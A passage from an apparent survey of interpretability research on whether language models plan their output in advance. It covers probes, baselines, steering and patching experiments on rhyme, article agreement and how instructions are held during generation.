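Other probes predict whether the model will solve a problem. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from the last few prompt positions and compared them with two baselines that used only the prompt's text. One baseline used word frequencies, with extra weight for words that are rare across prompts, and the other used the number of words. The table gives some of their scores, on the same scale as those of Heo and colleagues.

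| Model and task | Probe | Word frequencies | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, high reasoning effort | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Some of the probes look less impressive when compared with the baselines. The programming probe has the highest score in the table but beats the word-frequency baseline by only 5 points. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, counting the words in the problem worked better than the probe.

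Lugoloobi and colleagues also distinguished difficulty for humans from difficulty for the model, using competition problems with difficulty ratings based on school students' results. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.87 with difficulty for humans and 0.64 with the model's own success rate, compared with 0.72 and 0.47 for predictions based on word frequencies. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, so the activations contain some information about which problems this particular model is likely to fail.

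The signal weakened when the model reasoned for longer before answering. Between low and high effort, GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on maths rose from 87% to 92%, while the linear probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still scored 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still present but no longer in a linear form. The higher success rate also left fewer failures to train the probe on. The weakening matters for the strongest models of late 2026, which often reason at length, because a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for the outcome to depend on what happens after the prompt.

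### Why a prediction is not a plan

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 story openings set at a pond and 100 set on a farm, and asks it to introduce an animal. The model writes about a duck in 80 of the pond stories and 10 of the farm stories. A probe that detects only the setting, and predicts a duck for every pond story and no duck for every farm story, is correct for 80 pond stories and 90 farm stories, or 85% of the total. The activations it reads need not represent a duck, because the model could choose the animal when it reaches that word, by attending to "pond" in the prompt.

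The other properties have similar shortcuts. A request for an essay tends to get a longer response than a question about a date, and a hard problem tends to need more steps and produce more errors. In each case, the probe can predict the property of the response from a feature of the prompt.

If a model always chooses the most probable token, the prompt fully determines the response. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the activation at the prompt's last position almost certainly identifies the prompt. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore recover the prompt from that activation, run a copy of the model, and predict the whole response, even if the model had prepared none of it in advance.

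Mutual information makes the problem more precise. Write $I(A;H)$ for the amount that the activations $H$ reveal about a property $A$ of the response, and let $T$ be some feature of the prompt, such as its topic. Because $H$ identifies the prompt, it also determines $T$, and so

$$I(A;H) = I(A;T) + I(A;H \mid T)$$

The first term on the right is the information that the topic alone provides about the response. The second is the information that the activations add beyond the topic, which researchers try to isolate with a text-only baseline. But if $T$ is the entire prompt, the second term is zero, because the prompt determines the activations. Sion (2026) likewise argues in *Before the Choice* that the goal can only be to learn how the model has organised and used the information in the prompt, not to find new information in the activations.

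Random sampling also limits what a probe can predict, because the same prompt can produce different responses even though the activations at its end are the same in every run. If the model writes about a fox in four runs out of ten and an owl in three, a probe at that position could at most predict those proportions, not which animal a given run will contain. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the most probable token, and they suggest that future probes should predict distributions. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted something similar, the success rate over repeated attempts.

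### Does the story animal depend on what the probe finds?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that successfully predicting a model's later output isn't enough to show planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is predictable, but it doesn't need to plan. They reserve the term for cases in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Their main experiments test this for articles and rhymes, and they return to Dong and colleagues' story task in an appendix.

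They first repeated the probe experiment. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal, and kept the responses that contained one of the four most common animals. On Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on F1, a measure close to accuracy when the classes are balanced. Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters came close to 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

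On Llama, the scores were about equally high at every layer after the first. That is easier to explain if the probe detects the content of the story's opening than if it detects a choice of animal, which would probably take more layers to compute.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the animal depended on these activations. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. In every layer, they replaced the activations at the first prompt's last position with those from the second prompt's last position. This guaranteed that the response would begin with the token that had followed the second prompt. Any later position that attended to the replaced position also received the second prompt's information. If the choice of animal was stored in these activations, the second animal should have appeared.

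It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested. The original animal usually stayed, and it changed to any other animal less than 30% of the time. The last prompt position therefore had little control over the animal, even though a probe could often predict it from there. Hanna and Ameisen add that the text before the animal was seldom specific to it. One response introduced a "small, curious fox", though those adjectives fit many other animals.

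Despite this result, the model may already have made a choice by the end of the prompt. The patch left every earlier position unchanged, including the words of the first story. If those positions already favoured a fox, or if the model kept the choice in several places, changing one position would have little effect. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might have to change together, and that the patch worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the Qwen models. They also tested only one of the six properties, and others, such as response length, might depend more on the last position.

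In the original paper, Dong and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism by describing the causal role of these representations as a primary open question, so they did not claim to have shown that the model uses them. Their tests on new datasets also rule out some accidental patterns, but not the possibility that the representations only reflect the prompt's topic. A prompt about a pond makes a duck more likely in the story, whichever dataset the prompt comes from. There is good evidence that activations at the end of the prompt contain easily readable information related to the coming response, but it doesn't show that this information is a plan.

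### Which controls would make the case stronger?

A text-only baseline should be as strong as researchers can make it. One based on word frequencies can't distinguish "a dog chased the cat" from "a cat chased the dog". A stronger baseline would be a probe on a different language model that processed the same prompts. If that probe predicted the first model's responses equally well, the original probe would probably be detecting the prompt's meaning rather than the first model's preparation for its response.

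Matched prompts can remove a shortcut more directly. Sion used small artificial worlds in which a model chooses one of several paths, and tried to use a probe to recover what would have happened on a path the model did not choose. In the first test, the probe was right on both worlds in a pair only 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that had the text and the model's choice. A later analysis found another flaw, which was that a probe could sometimes identify the right path just by eliminating the chosen one.

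Sion then built pairs of cases with the same chosen path and the same activations for the candidate paths, but different correct answers. A decoder that uses only these shared parts must give the same answer in both cases, so it can be right in at most one. Any average above 50% would have to come from something that differs between the cases. The probe scored 52.1%, which was not distinguishable from chance. The design shows how to rule out decoding that relies only on the shared parts, but the result doesn't prove that the model represents no alternatives.

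To check whether the probe was memorising, Balp-Straffon and colleagues shuffled the outcomes among their prompts, and accuracy fell to chance. That rules out some errors in the procedure, but the test is weak because shuffling leaves no pattern to learn. A stricter control task would give each of the 41 conflicts a random but fixed label, to test whether the probe could work just by identifying the conflict and predicting its usual outcome.

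Researchers can test for the same shortcut by holding out whole types of instruction. In Heo and colleagues' results, a probe that looked useful on new tasks was nearly useless on new instruction types. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) takes a similar approach with probes that predict the difficulty of planning problems, leaving out one whole task at a time. It also compares the probes with baselines that use only the task's identity or surface features such as the number of available actions.

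Showing that the model uses this information requires an intervention with its own control, which none of these comparisons includes. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a model would call an external tool, before it had written any reasoning. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations changed some of the decisions. A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses random directions at right angles to the probe's as its control.

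The responses must also remain coherent. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering tests, the automatic checker counted 28% of responses as obeying the system prompt, but 98% of all responses were repetitive loops.

Cases where the model breaks the constraints in the vaccine request would be especially informative. If every response has exactly five bullet points, a probe that predicts five may only be detecting the number in the prompt. But suppose the model sometimes writes six, and a probe can predict which prompts will lead to the extra one, including prompts on new topics and with other requested numbers. That information is not in the request. If patching the relevant activations then removed the sixth bullet point without damaging the rest of the response, that would be good evidence that the model had partly determined the length of the list before it wrote the first word.

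## Do models plan towards a required ending?

A good test of planning needs an ending that the words before it have to fit. An animal in a story is a poor test because almost any sentence can introduce a fox. Rhyme and grammatical agreement are better tests. In a rhyming couplet, the end of the first line fixes the sound that must end the second, about eight tokens later, and a program can check the rhyme against a pronouncing dictionary. In agreement, a word that the model has not yet written determines the form of the word it is writing. For example, "accountant" requires "an" rather than "a".

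A model could write rhyming couplets without planning, by composing most of the second line with no regard to the rhyme and looking for a rhyming word only at the end. Or it could choose the ending first and write a line that leads there. The finished couplets could look much the same, so we can't tell from the text alone which method the model used. The conditioning formula implies that a good predictor should make "an" more likely when "accountant" is likely to follow, but it doesn't show whether the network does so by representing the word "accountant" in advance.

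Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning has two conditions, which they call forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation formed after $n$ tokens causes the model to write a particular word or concept at position $n+k$, where $k>1$, so at least one other token comes in between. In backward planning, that representation also shapes the words leading up to the planned one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might cause the model to write "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning only, because the model would probably have written "is" next whatever the capital was.

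### The carrot and the rabbit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the best-known experiment on planning, which used the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to improvise until the last word, then use one pathway to make sure the word made sense and another to make sure it rhymed.

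To look inside the model, the researchers used a transcoder, an extra network trained to imitate the model's feedforward layers. A transcoder breaks the activity of these layers into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which earlier features had contributed to the word "rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

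They then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" (quoted in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the Plan?*, 2026). The words before the ending changed too, since "like a starving" suits a rabbit and "a powerful" suits a habit. The experiment therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. When they injected a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

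*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) gives further details of this experiment. Across 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the researchers tried the same change at each position of the prompt in turn, and it had an effect only at the line break.

The injections show that the model can write towards a word placed at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that the model does this on its own, because it removes a feature that was active without any injection. But the position test used a single poem, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the others or the model doesn't always plan. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Other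 researchers can't repeat the experiment, because neither the model nor the transcoder is public.

### How a model gets from "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied much shorter plans in five open Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and publicly available transcoders. A typical prompt in their main dataset gives one worked example and then continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "a" or "an" before the noun. The dataset has 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which call for "an".

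In the 14-billion-parameter model, researchers could trace the steps at the final "is". The description activates features for "accountant", which activate features that raise the probability of the word itself. Those features then activate others that raise the probability of "an". The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

To test whether the models relied on this circuit, the researchers took the prompts each model had answered correctly and set the features for the relevant noun, such as "accountant", to zero. This lowered the probability of the correct article. On the prompts each model had got wrong, they multiplied the same features by five, which raised the probability of the correct article. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

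Both changes affected almost only the prompts that needed "an". English uses "a" far more often, so a model that always writes "a" is usually right. It needs information about the noun only when it should write "an" instead.

Amplifying the "accountant" features must raise the score for "an" mostly through other features. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the features raise it directly, by pointing in a similar direction to the output for "an". They amplified the features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker, and the change harmed the models as often as it helped.

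The model may also treat "an accountant" as one long word. The researchers tested this with a second task, in which the model completes sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number. They found a similar circuit, in which features for "1" activate features for "is". The model is much less likely to treat "is 1" as a single word. This evidence covers fewer cases, though, since features for the answer were common only when the answer was small.

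Success depended heavily on model size. On the article task, the two smallest models always wrote "a", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes wrote "an" where it was needed, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80% of the time. On the second task, every model gave the right number when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, but the small ones wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog" when they had to choose the verb themselves. The small models could do the arithmetic, but did not use the answer to choose the verb before it.

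The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. Many features for the coming noun were active when the models wrote "an" correctly, and far fewer when they failed. Amplifying those features often corrected the mistake.

The mechanism doesn't extend to every kind of agreement. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. Features for the coming noun were mostly absent, and changing the few that existed had little effect. The models did better with Chinese measure words, which come before a noun and depend on it, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a test of only ten sentences, swapping the features for the coming noun produced the matching measure word between 20% and 52% of the time, and the rate generally rose with model size. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the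 models learn separate planning circuits for common patterns rather than one general ability to plan.

### Rhyming without much preparation

All these plans extend just past the next word. To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had the same models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80%.

The circuit found for rhyming looks more like a late lookup than a plan. After the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model starts the second line with little sign of preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending become active. They cause attention heads to read from the end of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" are active. This brings the sound into the second line, and the model writes "laid".

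Interventions supported this account. Amplifying the features that represent the approaching end of the line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing them cut the larger models' rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. A model that works this way needs only to detect when the rhyme is due and retrieve the sound from the earlier text, so it doesn't have to carry the rhyme through the line.

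The rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line control how the second line ends, which counts as forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these features and added those from another couplet. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is moderate given that they normally rhyme only about 60% of the time.

Steering also changed the words in the middle of the line, but the changes didn't clearly lead up to the new rhyme. To check, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered second lines, then had the model fill in the missing word while steering it towards the new rhyme. A steered line written to suit the new rhyme should have made that rhyme easier to reach, but the model produced it about equally often from either line. When the model completed the steered line without further steering, it still returned to the old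 rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They take this as evidence against strong backward planning.

A few couplets had more specific features. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model began a line ending "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features while the models continued unrelated children's stories. One continuation said that a girl "saw a cat in the night", a natural setting for the word. But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, remained coherent and adapted the wording to fit it.

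### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 85 first lines for each of ten rhyming sounds to compute steering vectors from one sound to another, such as from "-ick" to "-ain". They computed each vector from the activations at either the last word or the line break. Then, while the model read a new first line, they added the vector, multiplied by 1.5, at that position only.

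Steering at the last word worked in every model. All but two models, both weak at rhyming, produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. For example, Gemma 2 9B would normally have followed a first line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it favoured "sun and rain" after "enduring".

To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether the words of the second line lead to the rhyme by themselves. They removed the first line, so that nothing indicated a rhyme, and the last word of the second, then had the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". If it returned a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance, the line had been written in a way that led towards that sound. All 23 models beat chance, and lines written under steering led to the new sound at close to the normal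 rate.

The tests differ, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, where it continued to bias the model towards the old rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed it, so their test could detect even a slight preference in the remaining words. Their steering vectors are also less selective than a chosen set of transcoder features, and so less likely to miss part of the rhyme information. A line can pass their test even if the model prepares for the rhyme only in the last two or three words.

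Their closer look at Gemma 2 9B suggests that the preparation does often come late. Two attention heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually mattered only towards the end of the second. Giving just these two heads the activations they would have had under steering reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four examples. The mechanism resembles the late lookup in the Qwen models, though in Gemma its result also affected the words just before the rhyme.

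They also tested articles, using questions that suggested answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering the models at the end of the question towards a different noun shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in the expected direction in all 23 models, including small ones, where Hanna and Ameisen had found little or no planning. A small shift in frequency is easier to produce than a reliable choice of "an".

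In a further test, they asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys remain if four of seven are lost. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. The number might have changed only because "is" calls for a singular, so they also added "is" to the prompt without steering. The model then never wrote "1", so the steering vector must have contained information about the number as well as the verb. Steering worked unusually well on this question. Overall, it changed the answer from "3" to "1" in only about 9% of cases.

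### Where do the models read the rhyme from?

Ma and Rui asked whether models move the rhyme information to the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. In the large models, these probes worked well, and much better than probes at the first positions of the second line. In Gemma-3, the line break's advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

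They then used activation patching on pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first lines ended "into the dark" and "into the night". When they copied activations at the rhyme word from the "night" prompt into the "dark" prompt, the model wrote "and then she saw a strange and eerie light". The table gives the share of lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

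| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that changing the rhyme word was highly effective in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. Changing the line break began to work at the same point and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines switched. The information thus moves from the word to the line break partway through the network, and later positions get much of it from there.

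Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. At the line break, three of them put at least 95% of their attention on the rhyme word. When Ma and Rui changed only what the five heads brought over from that word, 57% of lines switched rhyme. That is about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the layer where doing so worked best. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect. These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the full replacement runs from 48% to 78%.

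In the other large models, the probes could detect the rhyme at the line break, but replacing the activations there made almost no difference. The line break attends to the word before it, so its activations contain information about that word. The model can still get that information directly from the word instead.

It is not clear why Gemma-3-27B differs. Size alone can't explain it, since the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't behave the same way. Tokenization alone can't explain it either. The Gemma models treat the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama merge them into one, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and don't use the line break.

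### How far do the two studies agree?

The two studies' measurements agree closely. In nearly all the models tested, both studies redirected the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, a model Ma and Rui did not test. When Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering vectors instead of patching, Gemma 3 27B switched rhymes 85% to 95% of the time at the best layers of the line break. The largest Qwen and Llama models still responded only to steering at the last word of the first line.

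Ma and Rui disagree with Maar and colleagues over what counts as evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues require an early representation that affects both the later word and the words leading up to it, but they allow that representation to be at the rhyme word. Steering changed both the endings and the words before them across their models, so they call implicit planning universal. Ma and Rui apply their stricter term, "planning site", only to a position where replacing the contents redirects the output. They are most interested in the line break, where a model could hold a plan separate from the word that prompted it. They describe the other models as conditioning on the rhyme word throughout.

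Changing the activations at the first line's rhyme word is almost the same as changing the prompt. The activations at "dark" represent the sound of "dark" because that word is the model's current input. If an intervention makes them resemble the activations at "night", the model will try to produce a rhyme for "night", whether or not it has planned anything. Successful steering there shows only that the ending depends on the first line, which is not in dispute.

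The test with the first line removed is stronger evidence, because it concerns the words the model wrote before the rhyme. But a model could pass it by attending to the earlier rhyme word at each token and slightly favouring words that lead to the right sound. It would then plan backward in Hanna and Ameisen's sense without having selected an ending. Maar and colleagues found little sign of a selected word when they tried to steer between "light" and "night", which rhyme with each other. The probability of the target word rose by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Most of these models therefore seem to represent the rhyme sound in advance rather than a particular word, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represented the word "rabbit".

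Even Gemma 3 27B doesn't depend on the line break alone. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the line break or the rhyme word, the model still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well, but performance collapsed when they blocked both. This fits with Ma and Rui's results, because blocking one source leaves the other intact, whereas patching gives the model false information, which it follows.

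Jacopin's results for smaller models support the same conclusion. Jacopin gave four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters a poem whose last line was missing. Replacing all activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. In a separate experiment at the line break, Jacopin amplified a feature for a rhyming word. The model nearly always wrote that word at the start of the new line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

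Jacopin says this limits the Claude result but doesn't refute it, because the models are far smaller and the features were found with a different method. The search favoured features that make the model more likely to write a word immediately, so it could have missed features that represent a word to be written later. Replacing the whole line break doesn't have this weakness.

The open models are all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Planning generally increased with model size within each family, and Maar and colleagues also found more of it in models trained to follow instructions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may increase the pressure to plan, because a model that writes "a" too early then has to continue from that word.

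### How far ahead does planning reach?

The rhyme in a couplet comes about eight tokens after the line break, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B both seem to prepare for it from there. *Internal Planning in Language Models* takes a more general approach and measures how much the computation on a prompt reveals about each later decision. The study compresses all the activations from the prompt, below the top layer, into one of a limited number of codes, $P$. It does the same for the top-layer activation that determines the token $\tau$ places after the next one, which gives $D_\tau$. The score is the mutual information between the two, relative to the largest value at any distance:

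$$\text{score}(\tau) = \frac{I(P; D_\tau)}{\max_n I(P; D_n)}$$

In a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the score was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that within ten tokens. The computation on the prompt mostly gave information about the first few tokens. The score fell just as rapidly in a larger model with 300 million parameters.

The result was different for models trained to find a path through a network of points, where an early wrong turn can make the goal unreachable. On short paths, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as though the model worked partly backward from the goal. They also contained 7.6 times as much information about a correct path the model didn't take as about a dead end, although the ratio fell to about 1.5 for longer paths. Similarly, both "rabbit"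 and "habit" were present at Claude's line break as possible endings.

These scores show that the planning horizon depends on the task, but they don't give a fixed number of tokens. Even the longer paths have only four intermediate points, so "far ahead" means a few tokens here. Mutual information also has the same weakness as a probe, because the prompt's activations can carry information about a later decision without causing it.

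Ma and Rui found a similar result in much larger models. In their control on ordinary text, the probes had lost the signal by eight tokens ahead. At the line break of a couplet, probes predicted the rhyming word far better, even though it was also eight tokens away on average. This is because the first line narrows down the last word of the second, while the word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text is seldom so constrained.

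Models also show little sign of planning far ahead on reasoning problems where they have to compute the result. For *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the answer from a model's activations at different points in its written reasoning. In one task, the model counted how often a digit appeared in a sequence and had to say whether the total was odd or even. Until the model had counted the last digit, the probes were right about half the time, no better than chance. Immediately afterwards, they were right more than 90% of the time. On easier questions, the probes detected early hints of the answer, but Xu and colleagues attribute these to rough pattern-matching.

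A closing sentence such as "Ask your doctor." differs from all of these tasks. It comes much later than a rhyme, and no study here tests a plan that spans 200 tokens. But the model doesn't have to compute the sentence, because the prompt contains the exact words, and the earlier bullet points hardly need to prepare for it. The model could copy the words from the prompt after finishing the fifth bullet point.

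## Where is an instruction held while the model writes?

When a model finishes its fifth bullet point about vaccines and has to write "Ask your doctor.", the instruction could reach it in two ways. The model may have condensed the request into a vector by the end of the prompt, with that vector driving the rest of the output. Or it may use attention to reread the words of the instruction whenever they matter.

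The accounts differ mainly over which cache entries matter, since in a standard transformer even a compact summary has to reach token 200 through attention. If the model relies on a summary, deleting the entries for the instruction's own words after the model has processed the prompt would hardly change the response, but if it relies on the words themselves, the same deletion should make it stop following the instruction.

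### Instructions as vectors

The idea of a compact vector comes from research in 2023 on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", for example, the model should write "late". *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) summarises the two main findings. Researchers could take a "task vector" from the activations on one prompt and insert it into another, and the model would then perform the first prompt's task. "Function vectors" made the method more systematic by averaging the differences between activations on contrasting prompts. But the answer in a task like this is a single word, so the vector's effect doesn't have to last.

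Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, applied the idea to constraints on longer responses. They paired each request with a version that added an instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for JSON. Let $x_i$ and $x_i^+$ be the residual streams at the last prompt token of the two versions, at one layer. The instruction vector is the average difference over $N$ pairs, scaled to length 1:

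$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i^+ - x_i), \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Averaging over many requests removes most of what is specific to Messi and leaves what the JSON prompts have in common. To steer a new response, the researchers added $c\,u$ to the residual stream $x$. For format instructions, they set

$$c = \bar{z} - x \cdot u$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average of $x_i^+ \cdot u$ over the prompts that contain the instruction. This raises or lowers the activation along $u$ to the level that is normal when a user has asked for JSON. The vector comes from the last prompt token only, but the researchers added it at every token position. They did so because models tend to drift away from instructions as they write.

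The tests covered four open models with up to 9 billion parameters. With neither the written instruction nor the vector, about 10% of responses complied with format instructions by accident, for example because a short answer happened to contain no commas. With the vector, about 30% did. With the written instruction alone, the same models complied 60% to 90% of the time, so the vector reproduces a modest part of the written instruction's effect. Adding the vector to the written instruction noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models.

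Some instructions fit into a vector better than others. Steering worked well for writing in lowercase and for highlighting parts of the text. The strength of a brevity vector could also be increased gradually. In one example, Phi-3's film plot shrank from 324 words without steering to 23 at the highest strength.

Steering worked poorly for instructions to end with a given sentence, like the one in the vaccine request. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to averaging over prompts that asked for different sentences, which preserves something like "end with a set phrase" but not the phrase itself. A vector might still be able to hold a particular sentence. When they computed a separate vector for each required word, from only 20 prompts per word, the models used the word more often.

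Adding the vector from prompts that said not to use a word made the model more likely to use it. The activations at the end of those prompts evidently represented the word more strongly than the ban. The researchers got the model to avoid the word only by computing a vector for including it and subtracting that vector.

These experiments show that a model can act on an instruction in vector form. But the researchers supplied the vector again at every token, so we can't conclude that the model normally keeps one available.

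### Can one activation replace the text?

Xu inserted a vector only once. The prompts had the form "As X, do Y", where X is a persona, such as an engineer, and Y is a task, such as reviewing a plan. For each prompt, Xu also ran versions with a neutral persona, a neutral task, or both. Subtracting the activation for the fully neutral prompt, $h_0$, from the activation for the neutral-task version gives the persona effect, $\Delta_X$. Subtracting it from the activation for the neutral-persona version gives the task effect, $\Delta_Y$. The inserted vector was the sum $h_0 + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$, which replaced the real activation at the last prompt position.

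Xu measured the damage over the next ten tokens, using teacher forcing, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. In Gemma 2 2B, with short personas, the median KL was 0.0004 when Xu made the replacement at layer 6, 0.03 at layer 10 and 0.37 at layer 14. So in the early and middle layers, persona and task combine almost by simple addition, and the next few tokens hardly change. Two Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

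But the persona's text was still in the prompt, so the model could have read it from there. To test this, Xu had Gemma write 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations of long personas and review tasks, and counted the responses that used at least one term typical of the persona, such as "single point of failure" for the engineer. Xu changed activations only at layer 14.

| Condition | Responses with a persona term |
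|---|---|
| Full prompt, no change | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| Sum of effects inserted at the last prompt position | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
| Persona effect subtracted at the last prompt position | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Persona text left out of the prompt | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

Removing the persona from the last prompt position made almost no difference, while deleting its text eliminated nearly all its effect. The table also weakens Xu's reading of the second row as a success for the sum, because inserting an accurate copy of the persona did no better than taking the persona out. This test therefore gives little information about how good the copy is.

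Xu next tried to use the vector in place of the text. The prompt began "As a thoughtful person", and Xu measured how far the model's probabilities were from those it would give with the long persona in place. The median KL divergence was 3.05 without any intervention. Inserting the sum of effects lowered it to 2.84. Even inserting the real activation from the persona prompt lowered it only to 2.64, which closes about 13% of the gap. Inserting the sum at several layers at once gave medians between 2.81 and 3.04.

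Xu concludes that the model keeps reading the persona text through attention as it writes. The results fit that conclusion but don't fully establish it, because Xu didn't block attention to the text. The subtraction also left the last position's keys and values unchanged in the layers below 14, and the persona may have spread to other prompt positions, such as the words of the task. The experiments do show that the last prompt position, at the layers tested, doesn't hold the only copy of the persona. Hanna and Ameisen's story experiment supports this, since replacing everything at that position rarely made the other story's animal appear.

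### Blocking the path from the instruction

An instruction might also affect a response by changing how the model processes the text that the instruction applies to. For example, a model might represent a sentence differently when asked to judge its grammar than when asked to judge its plausibility. The response would then depend on the sentence's activations, and the model would not need to attend to the instruction again.

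Waldis and colleagues tested this with five yes-or-no tasks, including judgements of grammar, stereotypes and world knowledge. Each prompt gave an instruction and then a text to judge. Accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points when they blocked attention from the judged text to the instruction, but by 58 points when they blocked attention to the instruction from every later position. The models therefore needed the instruction mainly to produce the answer, and hardly at all to process the text.

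The 58-point drop is probably larger than the loss of the task itself. Accuracy was about 66% when the instruction came first, so the drop leaves about 8%, far below the 50% or so that random answers of "yes" and "no" would score. Most responses were presumably no longer a plain "yes" or "no". Waldis and colleagues say they can't separate this loss of format from a loss of the task, and they treat the figure as an upper bound. Their probes support this reading. Even with the instruction blocked completely, a linear probe on the output tokens became only 3 points less accurate at detecting the right judgement. The output tokens still held most of the information, but the model no longer turned it into the requested answer.

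Training to follow instructions seems to act at the same stage. Instruction-trained models had much more information about the right judgement at output positions than their base versions did, but about the same amount at the positions of the judged text.

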